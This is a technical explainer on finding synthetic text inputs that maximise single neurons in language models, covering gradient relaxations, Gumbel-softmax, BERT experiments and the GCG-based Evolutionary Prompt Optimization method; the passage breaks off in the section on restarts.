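# Synthetic text inputs that strongly activate single neurons in language models, and what they explain in early and late layers

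## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does it mean to find its strongest input?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers and transform them step by step. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for each piece of the text. A given neuron's output is large on some inputs and close to zero on most others. Researchers want to know which inputs make it large, because those inputs are a clue to what the neuron does.

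Researchers can get a clue to what a neuron responds to by constructing a text that strongly activates it. A search procedure starts from arbitrary text, changes one fragment at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the neuron's output, until the text activates the neuron very strongly. The result is called a synthetic input or an optimised prompt. This work began in 2009 with networks that process images, where the result is a picture. The method is newer for language models and there is less evidence, especially on whether researchers can learn as much from the prompts about neurons in a model's last layers as about those in its first.

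### From a sentence to a neuron's activation

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, the units on which a language model operates. In the sentence "I love dogs", every word is one token, but longer words often break up. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. For each identifier, the model looks up a vector called a token embedding, a list of a thousand or more numbers that it learned in training. "I love dogs" therefore becomes three vectors, one for each position in the sentence.

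A layer has two parts, and both add something to these vectors. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "dogs" can come to carry something about "love". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP (many papers call it the feed-forward layer), works on each position by itself. Researchers call the running vector at a position, to which every part adds its output, the residual stream. If r is the residual stream on its way into a layer, then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out for the standard design, and leaving aside some rescaling steps, the layer computes

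r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and passes r″ on to the next layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that might come next.

Neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. The MLP first expands the vector r′ into a longer list of numbers and then compresses that list back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the longer list is one neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation:

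a = σ(w · r′ + b)

Here w is the neuron's list of input weights, one for each entry of the residual stream. The product w · r′ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The simplest choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy example with three inputs and no constant in their teaching page *Neuron Interpretation*. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the activation is ReLU(0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606) = 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

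What the neuron then does to the rest of the model depends on its output weights, a second vector v, as wide as the residual stream. The MLP multiplies each neuron's v by its activation and adds up the products:

MLP(r′) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + a constant vector

A neuron with activation zero thus adds nothing, and one with activation 5 adds five times its output vector. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The model studied in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) has this ratio, with 16 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 numbers, and 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 65,536 in all.

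Since the MLP treats every position separately, a neuron has three activations on "I love dogs", one for each token. In GPT-style models, which produce text from left to right, attention at a position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, so the activation at "love" depends only on "I love". Geva and colleagues therefore describe a neuron's response to the sentence as three values, for the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". In BERT, an older model, attention runs in both directions, so a neuron's activation at "love" can also depend on "dogs".

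Researchers count layers from the embeddings upwards and call those near the embeddings early (or lower) and those near the output late (or upper). These terms are relative to the size of the model. Layer 10 is well past the middle of the 16-layer model above, but it is in the first third of Pythia-12B, the openly available 36-layer model used for the experiments in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024). In that paper, "L10.N5" means neuron 5 in layer 10. Depth matters because it determines what a neuron receives. In the first layer, r′ contains the token embeddings and the result of one round of attention. In the last layer, it contains the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, so the path from the words of the prompt to the neuron's activation is much longer.

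### Neurons that respond to more than one thing

A neuron is easiest to interpret if it represents a single concept. Barez and colleagues describe one for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the current token is the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons don't correspond to a single concept. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. Many writers use the word more loosely and require only the large activations.

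Polysemantic neurons seem to be common and unevenly spread. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues reported that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur side by side in one layer, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. According to Feucht and Bau, a later study by Wes Gurnee and coauthors found a similar pattern, with neurons in early layers that activate on many unrelated phrases and some in middle layers that each track one kind of context, such as whether the text is Python code.

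The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose a layer had two neurons and three concepts to represent. It could give each concept its own pattern of values across the two neurons, such as (0.71, 0.71), (−0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, −0.97), which point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron would then be positive for the first and third concepts, and the second neuron for the first and second, so neither would stand for a single concept. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere with one another much less. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, however. Barez and colleagues stress that a polysemantic neuron does not prove it, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic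 neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

If concepts do lie along directions that many neurons share, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train for this purpose on the internal vectors of a finished language model. It re-expresses each vector x as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild x. Each entry in that list is an SAE latent, and in the original design its activation is

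f = ReLU(u · (x − c) + d)

with u, c and d learned in the SAE's own training. The formula has the same shape as the one for a neuron, so a procedure that searches for a neuron's strongest input can search for a latent's too. One difference bears on what the result means: the language model itself computes its neurons and uses them, whereas the latent is part of an outside description of the model.

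Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that SAEs rebuild the original vectors imperfectly and that their latents can be polysemantic too. They also compared neurons with SAE latents on a grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B, the choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on this task, which made the neuron-based account as compact as the one from SAE latents. This result is about groups of neurons on a narrow task, and a person might still make no sense of any one of the 200, but it is a good reason to keep studying neurons. Another reason is that the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a real unit of the computation, whereas no operation in the residual stream singles out one entry in this way.

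### Activation maximisation

To find a neuron's strongest input is to solve an optimisation problem. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated it for networks that take images, and named it activation maximisation:

x* = argmax h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation on the image x, taken before the nonlinear function σ, and argmax picks out the input with the largest activation. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ fixes the overall size of the input, since otherwise one could often raise the activation simply by making every pixel more intense. In the first layer, the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the solution is the unit's own weights, scaled to size ρ. Deeper units have no such simple solution, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels, computed how a small change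 in each pixel would alter the activation, moved the image a little in the direction that raised it, reset its size, and repeated this until the activation stopped growing.

They tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, and were surprised to find that most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. The method worked less well on larger networks. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and showed that an unconstrained search mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Recognisable pictures appeared once they added constraints that favoured more natural images. Their article also shows a polysemantic neuron, whose optimised images contained cats, foxes and cars.

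The version for text looks similar:

t* = argmax a(t), over all sequences t of n tokens

where a(t) is the neuron's activation at the last token, or, if one prefers, the highest activation at any position. No limit on size is necessary, because the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and nobody can turn one up. The same fact rules out gradient ascent in its simple form, since there is no slightly altered version of the token "dogs" to move to. Neither formula comes with a guarantee. Erhan and colleagues were already aware that a search like theirs may stop at an input that beats only its near neighbours, and a neuron's "strongest input" in practice means the strongest that somebody has found.

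### Three kinds of evidence, and what an explanation is

An older and simpler alternative to synthetic inputs is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most, called dataset examples. Geva and colleagues did this for 160 neurons, ten from each layer of their model, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in the top 25 passages for each. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, a possible sign of polysemanticity. The top passages for one neuron in the first layer ended in the word "substitutes", and those for one in the last layer were about television series. Dataset examples are real text, and they can show moderate activations as well as extreme ones. But they are limited to what the corpus contains, and a reader has to guess which part of a passage mattered.

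A synthetic input can be text that does not appear in the corpus. The main argument for using one, given in *Feature Visualization*, is that passages or pictures from a dataset contain many things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects, while optimisation does not favour including them. However, optimisation typically produces a single extreme example. Thompson and colleagues note that scanning a large corpus takes a fixed amount of computation that thousands of neurons can share, while every synthetic input requires its own search, so searching takes less computation for someone interested in only a few neurons.

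One can also study a neuron's weights without running any input through the model. Comparing the output weights v with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Geva and colleagues tested this method by checking whether the token that v favoured most was the one that actually came next in the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. They suggest that early layers may encode information differently from the output, which would mean the low rate there reflects a limit of the method. The input weights w are easier to interpret in the first layer, where one can compare them directly with the token embeddings. In later layers the residual stream contains much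 besides embeddings.

For judging synthetic inputs, an explanation of a neuron is a description that predicts when the neuron activates and when it does not, on text that was not used to form the description. None of this material is an explanation yet. For the first-layer neuron above, one possible description is "the word 'substitutes'". It predicts a high activation at the end of "the coach sent on two substitutes" and a low one at the end of "the coach sent on two replacements". It would be a poor explanation if the neuron also activated on some unrelated word, even if it fit all the passages that suggested it.

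OpenAI researchers tried to measure this at scale in 2023. They had GPT-4 write short descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, then scored each description by how closely the activations it implied followed the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Keller and Eisenmann report that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For the vast majority of neurons, the descriptions did not capture what the neuron did, partly because many neurons are polysemantic and partly because many correspond to no concept that people have a word for.

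## Why is text harder to optimise than an image?

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps. A pixel can move from green to red through intermediate colours, so a search can make it slightly redder, check that the activation has risen, and continue. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that there are no such intermediate steps between the words "green" and "red". A search over text can only keep a token or replace it with another.

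Trying every text is not feasible either. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and *Language Model Features*, a page on a personal website, reports that running the smallest GPT-2 on all of them takes about two seconds in total. But each additional token multiplies the number of texts by 50,257, so there are more than 10⁵⁶ texts of twelve tokens. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) still give the discreteness of text as the main reason researchers have made so little use of feature visualisation on language models.

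A neuron's activation has a gradient with respect to a token's embedding, because everything the model does after looking up the embedding is arithmetic on continuous numbers. One can therefore calculate how the activation would change if the embedding changed a little, but the changed embedding almost never belongs to a token. In the standard small version of BERT, a search can move to any point in a 768-dimensional space, but only 30,522 of those points correspond to tokens.

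### Optimising the embeddings directly

The simplest remedy ignores this mismatch until the end. Let E be the list of embeddings at the positions of a short text, and f(E) the activation of the chosen unit. The search solves

E* = argmax f(E)

over all lists of vectors, whether or not they belong to words. It runs gradient ascent from random vectors, as Erhan and colleagues did from random pixels, and then replaces every vector with the embedding of the nearest real word. Researchers call this last step projection, or snapping.

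The procedure doesn't ensure that the nearest word also activates the neuron strongly, and that word can be far from the optimised vector. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* that their optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest word. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

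*Language Model Features* argues that such a figure proves little, because cosine similarities tend to be smaller in spaces with more dimensions. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, an optimised vector whose nearest word was "calling" was closer to "calling" than "called" is. The point about the measure is fair, but the gradient method did badly in a test on the same page where the right answer is known. For four outputs of GPT-2's first layer, running the model on every token showed that the most activating ones were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Gradient descent on the embeddings gave "for", "im", "G" and "$", none of which match. However, four outputs tested on a personal website are not much evidence.

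Even a vector that lies near a word may have little to do with it. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) studies continuous prompts, which are vectors that researchers optimise to make a model perform a task. Different random starting points led to different vectors, and the words nearest to them seemed irrelevant to the task. The paper hypothesises that, close to any text, there is a continuous prompt that performs an unrelated task nearly as well as the best continuous prompt.

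Snapping works much better when a real token is certain to hit the target. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover real ten-token texts from the vectors GPT-2 computes for them in its last layer. At each position in turn, they optimised a free vector until the model's output matched the recorded vector, then ran the model on the nearest tokens to see which reproduced it. With up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of 450 texts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, they recovered 97.5% of 200 texts. In some failures, the free vector converged but the procedure still chose the wrong token. Their problem is easier than activation maximisation because the original token always reproduces the target, whereas the highest activation over all vectors may be far above anything a token can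 produce.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

The other early remedy optimises a set of weights on the tokens of the vocabulary, so that every input is at least a mixture of real tokens. A token's embedding can be computed by multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix M. The one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. If the entries can take other values, the same multiplication gives a mixture of embeddings. For example, 0.7 on "dogs" and 0.3 on "cats" gives a vector on the line between the two embeddings, nearer to that of "dogs".

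Poerner and colleagues tried three versions of this. In the loosest, the entries can be any numbers, and the search maximises f(XM) over the matrix X, which has one row for each position. The entries can then become very large or negative, which makes the input unlike anything the model met in training. The second version passes each row through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. This prevents extreme values, but the best blend may still spread its weight over a great many words. The third version adds random noise and a temperature τ to push the weights towards a single word:

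pᵢ′ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here pᵢ is the softmax weight of word i, and gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise g follows a Gumbel distribution, which gives the Gumbel-softmax its name. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) proposed the method in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* for training networks that make discrete random choices.

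Adding the noise gᵢ to log pᵢ and choosing the word with the largest sum is the same as drawing a word at random with probabilities p. If three words have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second is chosen 30% of the time. The search can therefore sometimes try words other than the one with the highest weight.

The temperature τ determines how much of the blend goes to the word with the largest weight. Leaving out the noise, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are unchanged at τ = 1. At τ = 10 they flatten to about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and at τ = 0.1 they sharpen to about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, which is nearly a one-hot vector. Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which low temperatures give blends close to real choices but gradients that vary widely between random draws, while high temperatures give steadier gradients but blends that resemble no single word. The usual solution, called annealing,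 is to start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. At the end, the search takes the word with the largest weight at each position.

Researchers still use relaxations of this kind outside the study of neurons. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), for example, optimises softmax weights with a temperature to recover a language model's input text from its output.

### A success on a small model

Poerner and colleagues tested these methods on their own implementation of Imaginet, a network designed by other researchers. Instead of a transformer, it has a shared layer of word embeddings and two recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state of 1,024 numbers. One recurrent network predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene that the sentence describes. The training data were 566,435 captions of photographs.

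Poerner and colleagues chose 160 units at random in the projection layer, the network's output stage, and searched for the best input for each. In the running state, a single unit is too easy a target because its activation quickly reaches a ceiling, so they grouped units whose activations tended to rise and fall together and maximised each group's average. They compared each method with corpus search, which picks the most activating dataset example. Three methods (ascent on embeddings, unconstrained weights and plain softmax) could not match corpus search once the researchers converted their results into real words. Gumbel-softmax beat it in both networks, for single projection units and for groups, and all four differences were highly significant (p < 0.001). In the seven examples in the paper, the optimised five-word input produced an activation 16% to 43% higher than the best five words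 from the corpus.

Some of the examples are informative. In the language network, the best corpus phrase for the "race" unit was "finish line at a horse", and the optimised phrase was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspellings come from the model's dictionary). The optimised phrase suggests that the unit responds to motorcycle racing as well as horse racing. For the "umbrella" unit, the optimised phrase ended in "under an", as one would expect before that word.

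That unit is easy to interpret because each projection unit in the language network is the score for one possible next word, so its meaning is known in advance. These units are not neurons in the sense used for transformers, and the experiment does not show that the method would explain a unit whose role is unknown. Poerner and colleagues also assume that a higher activation means a better representation. They did not check whether the optimised phrases predict a unit's behaviour on new text.

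### The same method on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT, starting every run from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the chosen neuron. The search could change any word, so it should have been able to improve on its starting point. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, though the sentence became gibberish. In other runs the activation fell, and the search could not reliably recover even the starting value. Changing only one word worked more often than changing all of them, but it also failed in some cases. Bäuerle and Wexler give no success rates.

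To find out why, they compared the activation of the blend with that of the text made from the top-weighted token at each position. Early in a run, when the temperature is high, the blend can activate the neuron more strongly than any single token in it would. The two activations converge only as the temperature falls, and by then the search may have discarded the tokens it needed. In one example, "hands" was the most activating word in the whole vocabulary at the chosen position, but the search had already given it a very small weight. As the temperature dropped, the choice narrowed to three word fragments, "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

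Their other explanation is that a neuron's activation can be high at one point in embedding space and low all around it. In a different sentence, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the words closest to it in embedding space did not, and none of them was among the thirty most activating words. A gradient can only lead a search to such a word if the activation starts to rise some distance away from it.

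Bäuerle and Wexler then tried the method on an easier problem. They recorded all of a layer's activations on a given sentence, then used the same optimisation to reproduce them, starting from a random sentence. This worked comparatively well, so the method can work on some problems. It was consistently harder for later layers, where the search replaced words like "for" and "and" with seemingly random ones and some others with near equivalents, such as "venues" in place of "sites". They take this as a sign that BERT moves from the details of a text to its general meaning.

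The result may have more to do with the search than with BERT. Słowikowski and Majewski also found that short, common function words accounted for most of their errors, which they attribute to many tokens lying close to these words in embedding space. They still recovered nearly every text from the last layer of GPT-2, so the exact words could be recovered from that layer. The two studies used different models, and GPT-2's input is easier to recover because the search can proceed one token at a time from left to right. But failing to recover a word from a late layer does not by itself show that the layer has lost it.

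### Optimising without any constraint

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) instead let gradient ascent produce any input, then checked how close it was to a word. They did this because forcing the search to end on a word would hide cases where the most activating input lies between words or far from all of them.

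Their input was a single token between the two special markers that BERT puts at the start and end of a text. They represented the token as a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, as in the loosest of the three versions above. Starting from random values, they ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent on the activation of one unit, keeping the markers and the model's weights fixed. They did this for 77 randomly chosen units in each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in all. For comparison, they ran the model on every word in the vocabulary and recorded which one activated each unit most.

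Their "neurons" are the 768 outputs of each layer's MLP, after it has compressed its hidden units back to the width of the residual stream. These differ from the neurons defined earlier, because each output is a weighted sum over all 3,072 hidden neurons in a BERT layer. Other work on BERT uses the word in the same way, including *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024), which counts the same 12 × 768 = 9,216 outputs. A sum over thousands of neurons is less likely to represent a single concept than one neuron is, so a negative result for these outputs does not carry over to the hidden units.

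The optimised vectors reached a mean activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each unit reached a mean of 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as word embeddings, so their length does not explain the difference. Their mean cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124. For comparison, Baeumel and colleagues note that "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the units, the word closest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the unit most.

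A rough calculation supports this reading of the similarity figure and accounts for the objection about high-dimensional spaces. If the embeddings of 30,522 words pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 by chance. Real embeddings are not random, but a similarity of 0.124 gives no reason to think that the nearest word means anything.

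Baeumel and colleagues also tested whether these figures changed with depth. The activation of the optimised vectors fell by an average of 1.87 per layer, or about 21 over the whole model, which is half the overall mean. That of the best words fell by only 0.03 per layer. Similarity to the closest word rose by 0.005 per layer and reached 0.159 in the top layer. All three trends were statistically significant, though the similarity test has 2,026 degrees of freedom where 924 units would give 922, so it seems to use a different set of vectors. The trends do not show that units in later layers are more like words, since a similarity of 0.159 is about that of "sofa" and "unit". The fall in activation is also hard to interpret, because these are raw activations and the typical size of a layer's outputs may change with depth.

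### Groups of units

Baeumel and colleagues then asked how many units it takes to represent a word. For each of 100 target words, they selected the top 10, 100, 250 or 450 units, ranked either by absolute activation or by activation relative to the highest that any word produced in that unit. They used gradient ascent to find a vector that maximised the group's average activation. The table shows how often the target was the closest word to that vector.

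| Units in the group | Ranked by absolute activation | Ranked by relative activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

With 250 units, the optimised vector for "crowd" was closest to "crowd", then to "crowds" and "audience". The gap in activation between the optimised vector and the target word also shrank, to a factor of 1.7 for groups of 450 units ranked by relative activation. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes words in clusters of 250 to 450 units.

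They admit that the design may seem circular, because they picked each group from the units that the target word activated. A simpler explanation for the trend is that the more units the objective includes, the more of the word's own activation pattern the search has to reproduce, and the fewer vectors can do that. As more units are added, the task approaches the reconstruction problem that Słowikowski and Majewski solved almost completely. The experiment therefore shows that gradient ascent can recover a word when the target is specific enough, but it is weaker evidence about how many units BERT uses to store a word.

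### Are words unfaithful, or are the vectors adversarial?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude from the 3% figure that words are not faithful descriptions of single units, and that methods that force the input to be a word, such as Gumbel-softmax, miss most of what a unit encodes. This assumes that the activation of 42.5 reveals something about the unit's role, but BERT never receives the kind of vector that produced it when reading text. Every token reaches the first layer as one of 30,522 embeddings plus information about its position and segment, and the optimised vectors lie in a separate region of the space. A unit's response to them is a property of the function the model computes, and may have nothing to do with language.

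Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that in a space this large, the search may have found maxima in an uninterpretable region, which would make the vectors adversarial inputs. The same thing happens with images when the search has no constraint to keep it near natural pictures. Their first experiments with similar constraints brought the vectors closer to words. All their findings on single units fit the adversarial explanation as well as they fit the claim that the units encode something other than words.

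The comparison also leaves out context. The best word scored 1.28 with only the two markers around it. A unit that responds to a phrase, or to a word in a particular kind of sentence, would score low on this test even if ordinary text described it well. The data do support the narrower claim that the nearest word to an unconstrained vector is useless as a label for the unit.

Thompson and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by searching only over real tokens, using gradients just to decide which replacements to try. Słowikowski and Majewski's comparison with an earlier program, SIPIT, suggests that staying close to real tokens also helps in continuous optimisation. SIPIT snaps its vector to a token at every step and stops as soon as one fits. It recovered all 100 test texts and was 27 to 47 times faster than the version that snapped only at the end.

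## How does Evolutionary Prompt Optimization write a fluent, strongly activating prompt?

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) starts from twelve random tokens and replaces one token at a time to raise a neuron's activation while keeping the prompt predictable to a language model. Thompson and colleagues designed it by combining an existing gradient-based way of choosing replacements with a new way of deciding which of the changed prompts to keep.

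### Estimating the effect of a swap

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 12-token prompt has 12 × 50,256 = 603,072 neighbours that differ from it in one token. Testing them all to find the best would take 603,072 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output) just to change a single token. Gradients give a rough estimate of the effect of every replacement at once.

The estimate uses the same one-hot vectors as the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Let x be the table of these vectors, with one row per prompt position, and let x(i, b) be the entry for token b at position i. Looking up an embedding by token number has no derivative, but, as Cardoso and colleagues explain, multiplying row i by the embedding matrix M gives the same embedding and has a derivative. The activation f therefore has a derivative with respect to every entry of x, including those that are currently 0. One backward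 pass, which works out derivatives from the output back to the input, computes all of these derivatives.

Replacing token a with token b at position i changes two entries of x. The entry for a falls by 1 and the entry for b rises by 1, a change that *OutFlip* (2021) writes as a vector of zeros with one −1 and one 1. If f responded to this change along a straight line, the effect of the swap would be

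f(new prompt) − f(old prompt) ≈ ∂f/∂x(i, b) − ∂f/∂x(i, a)

The second term is the same for every candidate b at that position, so ranking the candidates requires only the first. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x(i, b) = M(b) · g(i)

where M(b) is the embedding of token b and g(i) is the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at position i. A token therefore ranks high if its embedding points in the direction in which the activation rises.

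As a toy example with two-dimensional embeddings, suppose position i holds "dogs", with embedding (1.0, 0.0), and the candidates are "cats" at (0.8, 0.3) and "the" at (−0.5, 1.0). If g(i) is (0.2, 1.5), its dot products with the three embeddings are 0.20 for "dogs", 0.61 for "cats" and 1.40 for "the". The estimated gain is 0.41 from switching to "cats" and 1.20 from switching to "the".

The larger estimate, for "the", is less reliable because it assumes that the slope at "dogs" continues all the way to the new embedding, and "the" is five times as far from "dogs" as "cats" is. *GlitchMiner* (2024) emphasises that a first-order Taylor approximation like this is most accurate close to its starting point. Real embeddings lie far apart, so EPO uses the estimate only to shortlist changes, then runs the model on the changed prompts to get their true activations. Cardoso and colleagues have since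 measured how noisy the estimated rankings are.

The estimate also requires a nonzero gradient. If σ is ReLU and the neuron's activation is 0 on the current prompt, every derivative of f is also 0, and the ranking contains no information about the neuron. A program can avoid this by using the value before σ, as Erhan and colleagues did for images.

### The GCG step

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, 2018) introduced swaps guided by one-hot gradients for text classifiers, mostly ones that read text character by character. It estimates the effect of every possible swap with a single backward pass, instead of running a forward pass for each one (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). HotFlip tries only the swap with the best estimate, so an error in the estimate can put a poor swap into the text. *AutoPrompt* (2020) instead keeps the k best-ranked tokens at a position as candidates, and finding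 them takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass.

AutoPrompt ranks tokens with the product M(b) · g, whereas HotFlip uses one-hot gradients. By the chain rule above, the two methods produce the same ranking, although *GlitchMiner* treats the choice between them as a difference in accuracy. The number of candidates the program then checks matters more.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks many candidates spread across the whole prompt. One step works as follows:

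1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the current prompt to obtain the table of derivatives.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most favourable derivatives.
3. Create a batch of new prompts. For each one, copy the current prompt, choose a position at random, and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the prompt with the best true score.

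Each position is a "coordinate", and the search is "greedy" because it always keeps the best prompt in the current batch, regardless of how that choice affects later steps. The search picks tokens at random from the shortlist because the estimates used to rank them are unreliable. If it always took the token with the best estimate, it would also try the same few swaps at every step until the prompt changed.

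GCG maximizes a neuron's activation without favoring ordinary text, so its prompts are usually jumbles of word fragments, punctuation and characters from different scripts.

### Adding a penalty for unpredictable text

EPO changes the score. For a prompt t of n tokens, Thompson and colleagues define

L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the neuron's activation and C(t) is the prompt's mean cross-entropy:

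C(t) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability that a language model assigns to the token at position i, given the tokens before it. If the model assigns three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, their surprises are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61 nats, and the mean is 2.53. The perplexity is e^2.53, or about 12.6, so the model was on average as uncertain as if each token were one of about 13 equally likely options.

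The first token of the prompt has nothing before it, so an implementation has to put a start marker in front of the prompt or leave the first token out of the average.

λ sets how much activation the search will trade for a more predictable prompt. At λ = 2, a change that lowers cross-entropy by 1 nat raises the score if it reduces activation by less than 2 units. At λ = 0, fluency doesn't count, and the score is the one GCG would use. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with the penalty's sign reversed, so minimising that version as a loss would reward improbable text.

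The model that computes C(t) can differ from the one that contains the neuron, as long as both split text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models required more computation but produced prompts that were easier for a person to understand. In the published experiments, they used Pythia-12B as both models.

EPO draws up its shortlists from the gradient of the whole score, including the penalty. A swap at position i changes the cross-entropy through the new token's own surprise and through the context from which the model predicts every later token. If the surprise at position i is written as −Σ x(i, b) · log p(b), summed over the vocabulary, the gradient's estimate of the new token's own surprise is exact, because p(b) depends only on the tokens before position i. The estimate for the later tokens is approximate, as is the one for the activation. With a large λ,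 the shortlist therefore fills up with tokens that the model considers likely at that point. Another program, AutoDAN, computes the fluency part separately when it chooses tokens. Thompson and colleagues think this is probably more reliable, but they preferred not to add another setting.

### One population, eight values of λ

A researcher cannot know in advance which λ will produce a useful prompt, because that depends on how readable the text has to be and on the context in which the neuron activates. EPO therefore keeps a population of eight prompts, each in a slot with its own λ, ranging from almost no penalty to a heavy one.

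At each iteration, the program uses the GCG procedure to make 32 altered copies, or children, of every prompt in the population. It runs the model on all 256 children and records the activation f and cross-entropy C of each. Every slot then takes the child that scores highest under its own λ, regardless of which slot's prompt it came from. Sharing the children is efficient because, once f and C are known, scoring a child under eight values of λ takes eight subtractions and no further runs of the model. Eight separate searches with the same amount of computation would each have only 32 children to choose from.

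Slots select with replacement, so several may take the same child. When Thompson and colleagues made each slot take a different child, the results were substantially worse. This is probably because one child is often the best available for two neighbouring values of λ, so one of those slots has to accept an inferior prompt.

Sharing also has a disadvantage. Cardoso and colleagues object that the population quickly converges on minor variants of a single prompt. Thompson and colleagues' published results fit this description. For one neuron, eight of the twelve prompts on the final frontier are variants of a line such as "Theater® is the latest hit on TV, streaming online or", and reading all of these variants adds little to reading one.

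The slots go only to children, so a slot's score falls if no child is as good as its parent. This can help the search leave a dead end, but it can also lose a good prompt. A program therefore needs an archive of prompts from earlier iterations. The twelve-prompt frontier came from a single run whose population never exceeded eight, so Thompson and colleagues must have kept some earlier prompts.

### Restarts

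Both GCG and EPO often get stuck in a local optimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though much better prompts exist. To reduce this problem, EPO shrinks the population to one prompt every 30 iterations. It draws a random number λr between 0.667 and 6.0 and keeps only the prompt that scores best under it.

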